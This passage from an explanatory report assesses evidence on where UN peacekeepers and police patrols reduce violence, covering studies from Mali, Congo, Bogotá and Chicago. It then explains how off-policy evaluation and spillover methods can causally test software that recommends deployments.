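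Zeng tested how far the result depends on the two groups having similar trends. The average effect over the first five years remained significant when the test allowed the trends to diverge modestly, but the ten-year average remained so only under stricter assumptions. By the tenth year, the chance was almost 12 points below its level two years before arrival, which a return to normal could not easily explain.

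The results for deaths were different. Using a second method that accounts for peacekeepers leaving as well as arriving, Zeng found a small fall in deaths in the first year. The fall was not statistically significant, and it shrank to nearly zero when Zeng left out Rwanda or Mozambique. In Rwanda, areas with peacekeepers averaged 39,255 deaths from one-sided violence in 1994 and 11 in 1995. The genocide had ended, so the estimate included an enormous fall in deaths that the peacekeepers had not caused.

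Eight to ten years after peacekeepers arrived, deaths were significantly higher than the model would otherwise predict. Most of the cells no longer had peacekeepers by then. The rise appeared no matter which country Zeng excluded from the analysis, and fighting that involved governments seemed to drive it. Night-time light seen from space, a rough measure of economic activity, declined over the same period.

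Zeng concludes that violence often escalates after peacekeepers withdraw. That may be true, but the study counts years from their arrival, and they stayed for between one year and the whole period. The timing of a withdrawal may also reflect where the war is heading, whether the UN chooses to leave or a host government forces it out. A more direct test would be to count years from departure and compare places that peacekeepers left with similar places where they stayed. Missions closing bases for lack of money especially need that estimate.

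A check with ACLED's data gave a different timeline. The chance of a conflict event did not clearly fall until about the fourth year. Battle deaths were lower between the fourth and seventh years, but recorded deaths from violence against civilians rose soon after peacekeepers arrived. Zeng considers these results consistent with the main findings, since peacekeepers again seem better at deterring violence than at limiting deaths. However, a mission that judged a base after one year would reach a different conclusion with ACLED than with UCDP. Neither dataset can rule out the possibility that the presence of peacekeepers led to more civilian deaths being recorded.

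### Counting events or counting deaths

An optimiser that minimises the number of places with a fatal event could recommend keeping a base that an optimiser minimising deaths would close. Expected deaths in a year are the chance of any fatal event multiplied by the average number of deaths in a violent year:

E[deaths] = P(event) × E[deaths | event].

Suppose that, over the long run, a base halves a district's yearly chance of a fatal event from 40 to 20 per cent, but deaths in a violent year rise from 10 to 30. Expected deaths then rise from four a year to six. The first optimiser would score the base as a success and the second as a failure. Their results would differ in this way whenever the chance halved but deaths in a violent year more than doubled.

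The second optimiser's advice could still be wrong. If deaths rise only because the peacekeepers eventually leave, it may be better to keep them there longer. But software that scores each arrival by what happens over the next ten years cannot separate the effect of their arrival from the effect of their departure.

Statistical convenience can also change what the software values. Like many researchers, Zeng compresses large death tolls so that a few massacres do not dominate the results. The transformation is

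asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1)).

One death becomes about 0.88, and 100 deaths become about 5.30. An optimiser that minimised the total of these transformed numbers would rank preventing one death in each of seven places (6.17) above preventing 100 deaths in one place (5.30). Zeng uses the transformation to estimate an effect, which is a common use, but anyone copying it into an objective should take this ranking into account.

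Zeng's results also depend on whether the comparison stays within a country. A simpler model that compared cells across countries associated peacekeepers with significantly fewer deaths. That association disappeared when Zeng compared only cells in the same country and year. Zeng attributes the difference to bias from host governments' consent, which the simpler model does not address.

Another possibility, which follows from an argument of Beber's, is that a mission may make a whole country safer, for example by reassuring both sides that the other will keep to a ceasefire. If attacks fall from 20 to 12 in every district, with or without a base, a comparison between districts will find no effect, although the mission prevents eight attacks in each. That result would mislead the Security Council, but the commander could correctly conclude from it that moving a base makes no difference.

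### A border that peacekeepers cannot cross

Nomikos looked for a comparison in which the UN's choice of where to send peacekeepers would matter less. Mali had a UN mission from 2013 to 2023, while neighbouring Burkina Faso had none. People, goods and armed groups cross the border freely, but peacekeepers could not. *Research Design* explains how this can serve as a natural experiment.

The method is a geographic regression discontinuity design. If d is a place's distance from the border, positive in Mali and negative in Burkina Faso, the effect at the border is the jump in violence as d passes zero:

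τ = lim(d↓0) E[Y | d] − lim(d↑0) E[Y | d].

The key assumption is that villages close to the border are divided between the two sides as good as randomly. Nomikos supports this with the border's history. France ruled both territories, the two countries fought over the line after independence, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice split some disputed areas in half. Travellers can see little sign of a border on the stretch studied, which lies between the only two developed crossings. Nomikos divides the land within 100 km of this stretch into cells of about 10 km by 10 km and covers each month from 2014 to 2020.

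The outcome is communal violence, meaning fighting between non-state groups, such as herders and farmers who dispute the same land. *Communal Peace*, a later chapter of the book, puts the predicted monthly chance of an outbreak at 0.32 on the Burkinabe side and 0.15 on the Malian side, and attributes the whole gap of 0.17 to the peacekeepers. Both figures look very high for such small cells, since the same chapter puts the monthly risk for a whole commune in central Mali at about 0.14. The comparison between the two sides is therefore probably more informative than either figure.

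The design deals well with differences in landscape and ethnic make-up, but it cannot separate the effect of the peacekeepers from the effects of everything else that changes at the border. Nomikos argues that the border is so faint that no other difference matters there. But each side has its own army, police and courts, and a national army can affect communal violence by protecting or arming one group. A village 90 km inside Mali may also differ from one 90 km inside Burkina Faso in ways that two villages at the border do not.

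Displacement could also produce the gap. *Research Design* notes that militants spread from Mali into northern Burkina Faso. If peacekeepers pushed some of them across the border, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. In an extreme case with equal areas, both sides would have had a risk of 0.235 without peacekeepers. Moving 0.085 of that risk across the border would give the published figures, 0.15 in Mali and 0.32 in Burkina Faso, without preventing any violence overall. Nomikos expects any spillover to make the two sides look more alike and so hide some of the peacekeepers' effect, which would be right if their presence also calmed the Burkinabe side.

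Full displacement is unlikely, because a farmer in Mali cannot easily move a dispute over a field to another country. The border comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that peacekeepers can restrain communal violence, though the estimate of 0.17 may be too high. It is weaker evidence on massacres by organised armed groups. Nomikos, Sener and Williams found no effect of peacekeeping on the targeting of civilians, so an optimiser should not use one estimate for both kinds of violence.

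### What the UN sends

Units differ, but the two-district example treats the spare patrol as interchangeable with any other. Nomikos compared troops from Togo and Senegal in Mopti, the region of central Mali next to the border. An increase from 0 to 500 Togolese peacekeepers in a commune was associated with a fall in the monthly risk of communal violence from 14 to 2 per cent. A similar increase in Senegalese peacekeepers made no significant difference.

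Nomikos argues that the two contingents' results differed because people in Mopti saw the Togolese as more impartial than the Senegalese. The Fulani, who are involved in much of the region's communal violence, have political influence in Senegal but not in Togo. In Kidal, a northern region where the Fulani matter less to the conflict, Nomikos found no consistent difference between the two contingents, as we would expect if this explanation were right. But the UN did not assign contingents at random. It sent several hundred Togolese to Douentza from 2014 and Senegalese troops to the capital of the Mopti region from 2017, by which time violence in central Mali had grown much worse. The models adjust for time and terrain, but with so few bases they cannot fully separate the effect of a contingent's nationality from the effects of where and when it served.

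Equipment and orders may matter too. Beber cites Peitz and Reisch as reporting that deployments in Congo with helicopters, aeroplanes or marine units tended to do better than infantry. Zeng studied the Congo mission's offensive against the M23 rebels in 2013, comparing cells with and without peacekeepers before and after the new orders took full effect. Deaths in clashes that did not target civilians fell by roughly 31 per cent, and total deaths by about 22 per cent. Deaths in attacks on civilians showed no clear change.

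The evidence from the offensive is weak. Only 11 to 13 of the 130 cells had peacekeepers in any quarter, and both falls were significant only at the 10 per cent level. The falls may also have had other causes, because the Congolese army's morale had improved and Rwanda and Uganda were becoming less involved. An optimiser set to minimise total deaths might recommend more offensives on this evidence, but the evidence gives no basis for recommending them to reduce attacks on civilians.

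Civilian work can also reduce violence. Hannah Smidt found that meetings the UN mission in Côte d'Ivoire organised between communities reduced communal violence. In Darfur, Allard Duursma found that local mediation made fighting between communities less likely to resume in the short term. Mediators may choose disputes that look solvable, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but both results suggest that a mission that can send only one more person to an area might sometimes do better to send a mediator than a soldier.

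A new base may also bring civilian staff and small aid projects, which the UN calls quick impact projects. A study that records only the base estimates the combined effect of everything that comes with it, so an optimiser that sends only soldiers may not get the same result.

### How well effects are known for different kinds of place

An optimiser needs τ(x), the effect of an intervention in places with particular characteristics, and a few studies provide some evidence about it. Beber reports that Cil and colleagues found no overall link between the local presence of peacekeeping troops and battle deaths in Africa, but did find fewer deaths where roads were dense. This is plausible, because good roads let a patrol reach more villages. Ruggeri and colleagues' results suggest that peacekeepers have more effect where fighting is already under way than where it might start. Results also differ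 between countries. Peitz and Reisch found that peacekeepers reduced violence in Congo, while Costalli found no reduction in Bosnia and Mvukiyehe and Samii found none in Liberia. In Darfur, Phayal found fewer civilian deaths where the UN was present, but found that the capacity of its troops made no difference.

This evidence is hard to combine into a formula. The studies use different outcomes, periods and measures of peacekeeping, and countries can differ in many ways at once. If peacekeepers did better in Congo than in Liberia, the reason could be the roads, the rebel groups, the mandate or the peacekeepers' methods.

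Even a large study has too little data to show much about how effects differ between types of place. Zeng's estimate for the first year is a fall of 9.1 percentage points in the chance of a fatal event, with a standard error of 2.7. Suppose an analyst splits the cells into two equally informative groups, such as those with good roads and those with bad ones. Each group has half the data, so the standard error of its effect is about 2.7 × √2 = 3.8 points. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is √2 times larger, or 5.4 points. The difference would have to be about 10.6 points to be statistically significant, which is more than the average effect.

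With eight types of place, each estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. An optimiser could still rank the eight types, but it would often put one first by chance. Its developers could reduce the noise by assuming that effects change smoothly with road density or distance, but the ranking's accuracy would then depend on that assumption.

The studies also cover larger areas and longer periods than a commander's decision does. Most compare bases over a year in cells about 50 km across, while the commander in the two-district example has to place one patrol for three months. None of them distinguishes bandits from a rebel column, the difference that makes South the better posting.

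## Randomised trials of patrols and targeted prevention

In the peacekeeping studies described so far, others decided where the troops went, and the researchers had to argue that those decisions did not distort their comparison. Random assignment makes that argument unnecessary, but no published trial appears to have used it to decide where UN peacekeepers go.

Experiments on peacekeeping have randomised smaller things than patrols. WashU's *Keeping the peace* describes one that Nomikos ran in Mali in early 2016 to test whether peacekeepers make people more willing to cooperate with other ethnic groups. In a separate survey experiment, Nomikos asked people how likely a dispute between communities was to turn violent. Those who read that UN peacekeepers had discovered the dispute thought violence less likely, but reading that French soldiers had discovered it made no such difference. These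 results concern what people expect and how they behave in an experiment, which may differ from what happens when a patrol arrives in a village.

The closest available evidence comes from trials that randomly selected which streets police or soldiers patrolled, or which people were offered help. These trials test the kind of causal claim that a deployment optimiser depends on, but most took place in cities where police faced thieves and gangs rather than armies.

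### Patrols that followed a forecast

Three American trials tested software that forecasts where crime will occur. The trials are old, and current models could probably make better forecasts, but the trials also tested what police did with the forecasts.

A lottery decided which police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, would use a forecasting model. The treatment districts used the forecasts as intended, according to the National Institute of Justice's summary of the final report (2014). But *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. Shreveport has few police districts, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

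The most favourable result comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) gave officers in three police divisions maps drawn by either an algorithm or a crime analyst (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*). CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, reports that burglary and vehicle crime fell by 7.4 per cent more per 1,000 minutes of patrol with the algorithm's maps, a statistically significant difference. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

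The result is also statistically weak because the trial randomised whose map officers received, but not how long they spent in the places marked on it. If officers had more time for those places on quiet days, days with more patrol time would have less crime even if the patrols did nothing. Comparing the two kinds of map removes this bias only if it was equally large for both.

In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomised 20 police districts to test three ways of using the same crime-forecasting software. In one group of districts, officers were just told at roll-call which areas the software had flagged. In a second group, a marked police car patrolled those areas, and in a third, plain-clothes officers patrolled them in an unmarked car. The remaining districts had no access to the forecasts.

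With marked cars, property crime in the flagged areas was 31 per cent lower than expected, but the areas were so small and the crimes so few that the difference was not statistically significant. Unmarked cars made no significant difference. Violent crime rose significantly in the roll-call districts, according to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*. With so many comparisons and so few crimes, that rise may be due to chance. Overall, CrimeSolutions judges that the experiment probably did not have its intended effects.

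The software would have received the same score for forecasting accuracy however the police responded to its forecasts. An optimiser that recommends a district therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of unit it might send there.

### Bogotá's 1,919 streets

A much larger trial took place in Bogotá, Colombia, in 2016. The new mayor wanted more policing and better services on high-crime streets, and researchers used a lottery to choose among 1,919 of them, counting each stretch between two intersections as a street. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, but most of the detailed figures below come from the paper's 2019 draft.

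For eight months, police spent an extra 77 minutes a day on 756 streets, on top of the 92 minutes that control streets received. The city also assigned 201 streets, including 75 of the 756, to extra lighting repairs and rubbish collection. It hired no more officers, so the extra patrol time came from other streets. Each patrol area had about 130 streets, at most two of which received extra patrols, so the others lost only about a minute a day each. Officers carried devices that logged their location every 30 seconds, so the researchers could check that patrols had followed the random assignment.

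Control streets averaged 0.743 recorded crimes over the eight months. Extra patrols reduced this by 0.098 crimes (13 per cent) and extra services by 0.133 (18 per cent). Neither reduction was statistically significant. Together they amount to about 100 crimes prevented on the treated streets.

Crime fell by 57 per cent on the 75 streets that received both patrols and services. Blattman and colleagues treat this result with caution, though an optimiser might give it too much weight. By chance, those streets had more crime to begin with, and the reduction was not statistically significant without adjustment for such differences.

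### Where the crime went

To measure displacement, the researchers sorted the untreated streets into three bands by distance from the nearest treated street, which was under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, or more than 500 metres away. Crime did not differ significantly between the two outer bands, so they combined these as the comparison for the nearest band. They included 77,848 streets outside the experiment that lay within 250 metres of an experimental street.

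Simply comparing streets near patrols with streets farther away would have been misleading, because streets in the crowded centre are close to a patrolled street under almost any lottery. Suppose there are 100 central streets with two crimes each and 100 suburban streets with one each, and that patrols displace nothing. Central streets have a 90 per cent chance of being near a patrolled street, and suburban streets have a 10 per cent chance. In a typical lottery, the near group has 90 central and 10 suburban streets and averages 1.9 crimes per street. The far group has 10 central and 90 suburban streets and averages 1.1. Patrols therefore seem to displace 0.8 crimes onto each nearby street.

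The remedy is to weight each street by one divided by its chance of being in the group where it ended up. For the near group this gives

(90 ÷ 0.9 × 2 + 10 ÷ 0.1 × 1) / (90 ÷ 0.9 + 10 ÷ 0.1) = 300 / 200 = 1.5,

and the far group also averages 1.5, so the false displacement disappears.

Neighbouring streets also tend to fall into the same group, so thousands of streets provide only as much information as a few dozen clusters. Ordinary formulas would have overstated the precision of the estimates. The researchers instead repeated the random assignment thousands of times on a computer, assuming that the programme had no effect, to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those they observed.

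The table shows how displacement changed the total.

| Streets | Number | Change per street | Change in recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extra patrols | 756 | −0.098 | −74 |
| With extra services | 201 | −0.133 | −27 |
| Within 250 metres | About 78,000 | About +0.01 | About +900 |
| Total | | | About +800 |

Nearby streets had about one extra crime for every 80 to 90 streets over eight months, an increase too small for any resident or station commander to notice. But there were so many of these streets that the increase outweighed the benefit on the treated ones. The best estimate is therefore that recorded crime in the city rose by about 2 per cent, though the data are also compatible with no change. The published paper rules out a total reduction of more than 2 per cent.

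Earlier reviews, mostly of American research, had concluded that streets near a patrolled hot spot also benefit. But half the studies had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and many looked for displaced crime only within a block or two. Even the Bogotá researchers could easily have missed displacement, because they had decided in advance to ignore it if the evidence fell below a certain threshold, and the evidence only just met it. They now think that rule was too permissive, because displacement can be too uncertain to meet the threshold and still large enough to cancel out the benefit.

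A change in reporting could also explain the rise. Official figures captured only about a fifth of all crimes. If officers on the next street led a few more victims to report, raising the share recorded from 20 to 21 per cent, recorded crime would increase by roughly as much as the study found. In a survey of about 24,000 people, residents of treated and control streets said they were about equally likely to report a crime. This makes a large change in reporting unlikely, but the survey could not rule out a change this small on nearby streets.

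Property crime accounted for all of the estimated increase, rising by 990 crimes while violent crime fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol can steal something elsewhere, while someone kept out of a fight may have calmed down an hour later. The draft also suggests that homicides and rapes fell, but it gives the fall as 5 per cent in one passage and 1 per cent in another, and the claim does not appear in the published abstract.

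Given these results, an optimiser's recommendation about the patrols would depend on how it counted crimes. It would recommend keeping the patrols if it counted only crimes on patrolled streets, but ending them if it counted all crimes in the city. If it gave enough extra weight to violent crime, it might still recommend keeping them.

### Soldiers in Cali and police in Liberia

Some trials have taken place in settings closer to peacekeeping. For *Mano Dura*, Blair and Weintraub (2024) used a lottery to decide which city blocks Colombian soldiers would patrol in Cali, one of the world's most violent cities. They used police and human rights records and a survey of more than 10,000 residents, and found little or no evidence that the patrols reduced crime while they lasted. Brown University's *Researchers find little evidence military policing reduces crime* quotes Blair as saying that "if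 anything, we saw an increase in crime after the intervention was over", which an evaluation that ended with the last patrol would have missed.

Results were better in Liberia, where a UN mission spent years helping to rebuild the police after two civil wars. Robert Blair, Sabrina Karim and Benjamin Morse randomised which rural communities received repeated visits from newly retrained officers. The visited communities had less simple assault and domestic violence, and people there felt more secure in their property rights, but trust in the police did not improve. Residents also became more likely to report crimes to the police, so the benefit could have looked smaller in police records than it was.

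Blair and a larger team then tested community policing in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda, in coordinated trials published in 2021. Officers patrolled on foot, held public meetings and gave residents new ways to report problems. Overall, this did not reduce crime or increase trust in the police. Police forces often moved officers and their commanders to other posts before the work could become established, and many lacked the resources to act on what residents told them. UN contingents also rotate, usually within a year, so a mission that relies on good relations with villagers may have the same difficulty.

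### Men referred by an algorithm and by outreach workers

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of READI Chicago with 2,456 men in five neighbourhoods. The programme offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month subsidised job and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into violence. The researchers compared an algorithm's choices of participants with those made by people who knew the neighbourhoods.

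Men entered the trial by one of three routes. An algorithm used police records to pick out the men most likely to be arrested for, or become victims of, a violent gun crime in the next 18 months. Outreach workers referred men they judged to be at the highest risk. A third group had recently left jail or prison, or was about to leave. Within each route, a lottery gave half the men an offer to join.

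All three routes found men in great danger. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men in the control group, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

The main outcome was an index that gave equal weight to three measures: how often the men were victims of shootings or homicides, how often police arrested them for such crimes, and how often for other serious violence. An offer of a place lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02. The trial therefore did not show that READI reduced serious violence overall. The results differed by referral route (see table). Actual risk is the share of control-group men involved in a violent gun crime within 18 months. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

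| Route | Men | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Joined if offered | Effect of an offer on the index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1,232 | 13.7% | 17.4% | 37% | +0.04 (−0.03 to +0.10) |
| Outreach workers | 878 | 8.9% | 14.8% | 78% | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
| Leaving jail or prison | 346 | 8.0% | 13.5% | 60% | −0.06 (−0.18 to +0.06) |

The men selected by the algorithm had the highest predicted risk, but the only clear reduction was among men referred by outreach workers. If the offer had the same effect in all three referral groups, a difference this large between them would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The men referred by outreach workers were also involved in gun violence far more often than the algorithm predicted, so the workers knew things that police records did not show.

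Take-up explains part of the difference. Outreach workers often could not find the men whom the algorithm had selected, and men who never heard of the offer could not benefit from it. As with the Security Council rota, the effect of joining is the effect of an offer divided by take-up. This is −0.10 ÷ 0.78, or about −0.13, for outreach referrals and about +0.10 for the algorithm's referrals, so low take-up alone cannot account for the gap. However, the estimate for the algorithm's referrals is very imprecise, and a moderate benefit remains possible.

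Combining outreach workers' referrals with an algorithm's risk predictions may work better than using either alone. Among outreach referrals, violence fell only for men whose predicted risk was above the median. It did not fall among the algorithm's referrals, even those with equally high predicted risk. Bhatt and colleagues do not know why. Outreach workers may have chosen men who were ready to change, or the men may have trusted them more. The finding is exploratory because only about 220 men, roughly a quarter of the outreach referrals, had above-median risk, and half of them were in the control group.

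The estimated reductions in shootings are large but rest on few events. Among outreach referrals who joined READI Chicago, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43 per cent. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) calls the reduction in arrests "unequivocal", but it amounts to about 14 arrests in the control group against perhaps three among the men offered the programme. Arrests are also a poor proxy for shootings, because Chicago police made an arrest in only 5 per cent of non-fatal shootings in 2016.

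The programme's overall result also depends on how the outcomes are weighted. When Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society instead of counting the three measures equally, the total cost fell by about half, which was statistically significant. With this weighting, the programme's benefits were about 4 to 18 times its cost. Most of that benefit comes from roughly 15 fewer arrests for shootings and homicides across all three routes. This fall in arrests was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing three measures.

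The *Protocol for the Houston Hospital-based violence intervention program* describes a planned trial of 274 people aged 16 to 35 who arrive at a trauma centre with gunshot wounds. Half will receive six months of intensive help from a case manager. The researchers will measure later gun violence from interviews, hospital records and deaths, without relying on arrests. But the trial is small. If 20 per cent of the control group were involved in gun violence again, the programme would have to cut that share to about 8 per cent for the trial to have a good chance of detecting an effect.

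### Armed groups that plan, negotiate and retaliate

The trials offer general lessons for a peacekeeping mission. Software can identify places and people at high risk, but that does not show that sending help to them will work. Local staff may know which people or places would respond best, so a mission should record their judgements and test them alongside the software's predictions. It also needs to count violence well beyond the places it patrols. The effect sizes are much harder to apply to peacekeeping, because armed groups behave differently from most of the people in these trials.

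Armed groups plan their attacks, so a commander who intends to punish a village can wait for a patrol to leave or choose another village. In this respect an attack on civilians may resemble Bogotá's thefts more than its murders. The mayor's office estimated that 81 per cent of the city's homicides in 2015 arose from fights and only 12 per cent were contract killings, so a patrol that broke up a fight might well have saved a life. Organised crime can also move much further than 250 metres. Blattman and colleagues cite research from Mexico that found drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased.

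Most offenders in Bogotá were young people acting alone, so a patrol on one street was unlikely to change what thieves did across the city. A rebel leader, however, can negotiate and give orders to fighters in every district at once. Suppose a mission uses a lottery to send patrols to 20 of 40 districts, and the leader responds by halting all attacks to gain a place in peace talks. Attacks will fall equally in all 40 districts, so the trial will show no effect, even though the patrols helped bring about the halt. If the leader instead attacks the patrolled districts to get better terms, the trial will show that patrols cause violence, but that effect may disappear once the two sides reach a deal.

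Retaliation is another danger. An armed group may kill villagers it suspects of talking to a patrol, perhaps weeks after the soldiers have left. Gangs also retaliate, but Bogotá's police stayed in the city after the extra patrols ended, whereas peacekeepers may leave a district entirely.

Targeted prevention has similar limits. Bhatt and colleagues think that therapy combined with economic help suits places where fragmented groups fight over slights and reputation, but may work less well against organised crime or violence used as a means to an end. They cite a trial in Liberia in which therapy for former members of armed groups helped the highest-risk men most. This result is encouraging for programmes that help fighters return to civilian life, but the men in the trial had already left their groups.

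In the two-district example, the trials are more relevant to South's bandits than to North's rebel column. They are a reason to check whether some of the five attacks a patrol seems to prevent in South have only moved to another road.

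## How to test a deployment optimiser causally

A mission can test a deployment optimiser in six steps: state the question, diagram the assumed causes, check the records, estimate effects from past deployments, run a trial, and keep monitoring once the software is in use. The early steps need few resources and may show that a trial would be pointless.

### The question, the causes and the records

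A causal test should specify a decision, an alternative, an outcome and a time horizon. For example, it could estimate how many fewer attacks on civilians would occur across the whole mission area over the next twelve months if commanders followed the software's weekly patrol plan instead of their own. The alternative is the commanders' present practice because software could do better than no patrols and still do worse than an experienced commander. Counting attacks across the whole area includes those that patrols displace from one part of it to another, and twelve months is long enough to include some of the harm that appears after a unit leaves.

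The evaluator then draws a causal diagram, in which each arrow is an assumption that one thing affects another. Arrows run from local danger to both patrols and attacks, which is the confounding problem. Arrows also run from patrols to attacks and to the share of attacks recorded, and from attacks in one district to later attacks in neighbouring districts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out do-calculus, a set of rules for working out from such a diagram whether existing data are enough to estimate how a new deployment rule would perform.

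The diagram also helps an analyst avoid adjusting for variables that a patrol has already changed. Kresin, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*, warn that such variables include recent outcomes. Suppose a patrol cuts a district's attacks from eight a week to four. If the analyst compares the district's attacks the following week only with those in unpatrolled districts that also just had four attacks, the patrol will seem to have had no effect.

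For each past decision, the records should show what the commander knew at the time, where the patrol went and what happened afterwards. The evaluator also needs an outside source, such as overlapping lists of attacks, to check how recording changes when patrols move. The choice of source can matter a great deal. *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects* (Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues, 2025) found recorded civilian casualties for only 112 of 3,159 American airstrikes in Iraq, or 3.5 per cent. Satellite images showed that civilian structures made up more than 15 per cent of the targets.

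### Scoring a new rule with old data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new deployment rule would have performed, using data gathered under an old one. The evaluator finds the places where the old decision happened to match what the new rule would have done. Places that were unlikely to match then get more weight, because they stand in for similar places that did not. If g(x) is the new rule's decision for a place with characteristics x, the estimated average number of attacks under the new rule is

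V̂(g) = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ × 1[Dᵢ = g(Xᵢ)] / P(D = g(Xᵢ) | X = Xᵢ),

where n is the number of places, Dᵢ is the decision that place i actually got and Yᵢ is the number of attacks there. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a mission has ten patrol units and 30 districts. Twenty districts are like North in the earlier example, each with 20 attacks in three months without a unit and 18 with one. The other ten are like South, each with eight attacks without a unit and three with one. The old rule sent eight units to districts like North and two to districts like South, and a rota decided which districts of each type got one. A new rule would send all ten units to the districts like South.

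| Districts | Matches with the new rule | Attacks in each match | Chance of a match | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 like North | 12 without a unit | 20 | 0.6 | 12 × 20 ÷ 0.6 = 400 |
| 10 like South | 2 with a unit | 3 | 0.2 | 2 × 3 ÷ 0.2 = 30 |

The new rule would have led to 430 attacks, compared with 454 under the old one. A plain average of the 14 matching districts gives 17.6 attacks each, or 527 for all 30, which would wrongly make the new rule look worse than the old one.

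The estimate depends heavily on the two patrolled districts like South, each of which counts five times. If one of them had suffered eight attacks instead of three, the estimated gain from the new rule would have shrunk from 24 attacks to four.

### No overlap and unrecorded intelligence

If the old rule had never sent a unit to a district like South, there would be no matches there to weight, a problem called lack of overlap. A program that simply added up the matches it found would report 400 attacks, in effect counting zero for the ten districts like South. The mission could fill the gap with a guess based on other places, but it would have to send some units to districts like South to get evidence.

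Unrecorded intelligence is harder to detect. Suppose that units make no difference in districts like South, and that commanders, not a rota, chose which two of the ten such districts got units. They chose these two because a trader had told them that the bandits there were leaving, so both districts would have suffered only three attacks each even without a unit. The records would look the same as before, and the formula would still give 430 attacks. But the new rule would lead to 470, because the other eight districts would still suffer eight attacks each. The mission would adopt the new rule expecting 24 fewer attacks than under the current one, when it would actually lead to 16 more.

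Doubly robust estimation protects against a different kind of mistake. The analyst builds one model that predicts attacks under each decision and another that estimates how likely each decision was. The analyst starts with the first model's predictions, then corrects them using its errors in the places where the old and new decisions matched, weighted as before. Suppose the first model predicts five attacks in each of the ten patrolled districts like South, or 50 in total. Its prediction is two too high in each of the two matching districts, and each of these counts five times, so the correction is −20 and the estimated total is again 30.

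With enough data, the result is right if either model is right. This is useful when analysts understand how commanders choose but not how armed groups behave, or the reverse. But both models use the same recorded information, so the method cannot correct for unrecorded information such as the trader's tip. Where there is no overlap, there are no errors to learn from, so the estimate depends entirely on the first model.

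### Learning a rule from the data

An optimiser does more than score one rule, since it searches for the best of many. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed a standard way to do this in 2018, called empirical welfare maximisation. As *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) summarises it, the method estimates average welfare under each rule in a chosen class and selects the rule with the highest estimate. A mission would select the rule with the fewest estimated attacks:

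ĝ = argmin V̂(g), over all g in the class.

The class might contain every rule of the form "send units where the local armed group has fewer than c fighters", with c anywhere from 10 to 500. A small class of simple rules is easier for a commander to understand and makes the search less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, but it may leave out the best rule. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager published a version of this method for observational data in 2021, which uses doubly robust estimates.

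The estimated benefit of the best-looking rule is usually too high. Suppose the software compares 20 rules that are all exactly as good as the commanders' present practice, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of ten attacks. On average, the best-looking rule will seem to prevent about 19 more attacks than present practice, though it prevents no more. Similar rules have similar errors, so the exaggeration would often be smaller in practice.

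The simplest remedy, as in the student-aid study, is to score the rule on data that was not used to choose it, for instance by learning from 2023 and 2024 and testing on 2025. The drawback for a mission with few districts is that each part of the data is small. Statisticians have also developed corrections that use all the data. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* cites work by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey on how uncertain the value of a selected rule is.

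The same problem affects constraints that the software has to estimate. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* (2026) notes that sampling error can make a rule that violates a constraint appear to satisfy it. A mission might require that a patrol plan lead to no more than two attacks on peacekeepers a month. If the software chose among hundreds of plans, it would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated.

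### Effects that spread across space and time

The calculations so far ignore displacement. To account for it, the mission has to compare whole deployments. If each of 40 districts either has a unit or doesn't, there are about 1.1 trillion possible deployments, and the mission observes only one at a time. Kresin and colleagues show that data can directly support estimates only for deployments like those that have occurred. Estimates for other deployments need a model of how events spread.

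The problem is simpler if we assume that violence spreads within certain areas but not between them, for example within a valley but not across a mountain range. *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference* takes this approach and finds that ignoring spillovers can worsen the allocation. It also notes that, when places affect one another, a partly random rule can do better than any fixed allocation.

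Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues developed a method that makes no assumption about how far effects spread (*Causal inference with spatio-temporal data*, 2022). They applied it to the 2,246 American airstrikes and 68,573 insurgent attacks that the US military recorded in Iraq from February 2007 to July 2008.

The method treats the war as a series of daily maps. Instead of asking what one strike did, the researchers asked what would have happened under a different strategy, such as six strikes a day instead of one with the same geographical pattern. A strategy here is a set of probabilities for where strikes fall, not a fixed list of targets. They then gave each day a weight:

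wₜ = Πⱼ f(Wⱼ) / eⱼ(Wⱼ), for the M days up to and including day t.

Wⱼ is the map of strikes on day j, f is how likely that map would be under the new strategy, and eⱼ is how likely it was under the military's actual practice. The weighted average of daily attacks estimates how many attacks per day the new strategy would lead to in any part of the country.

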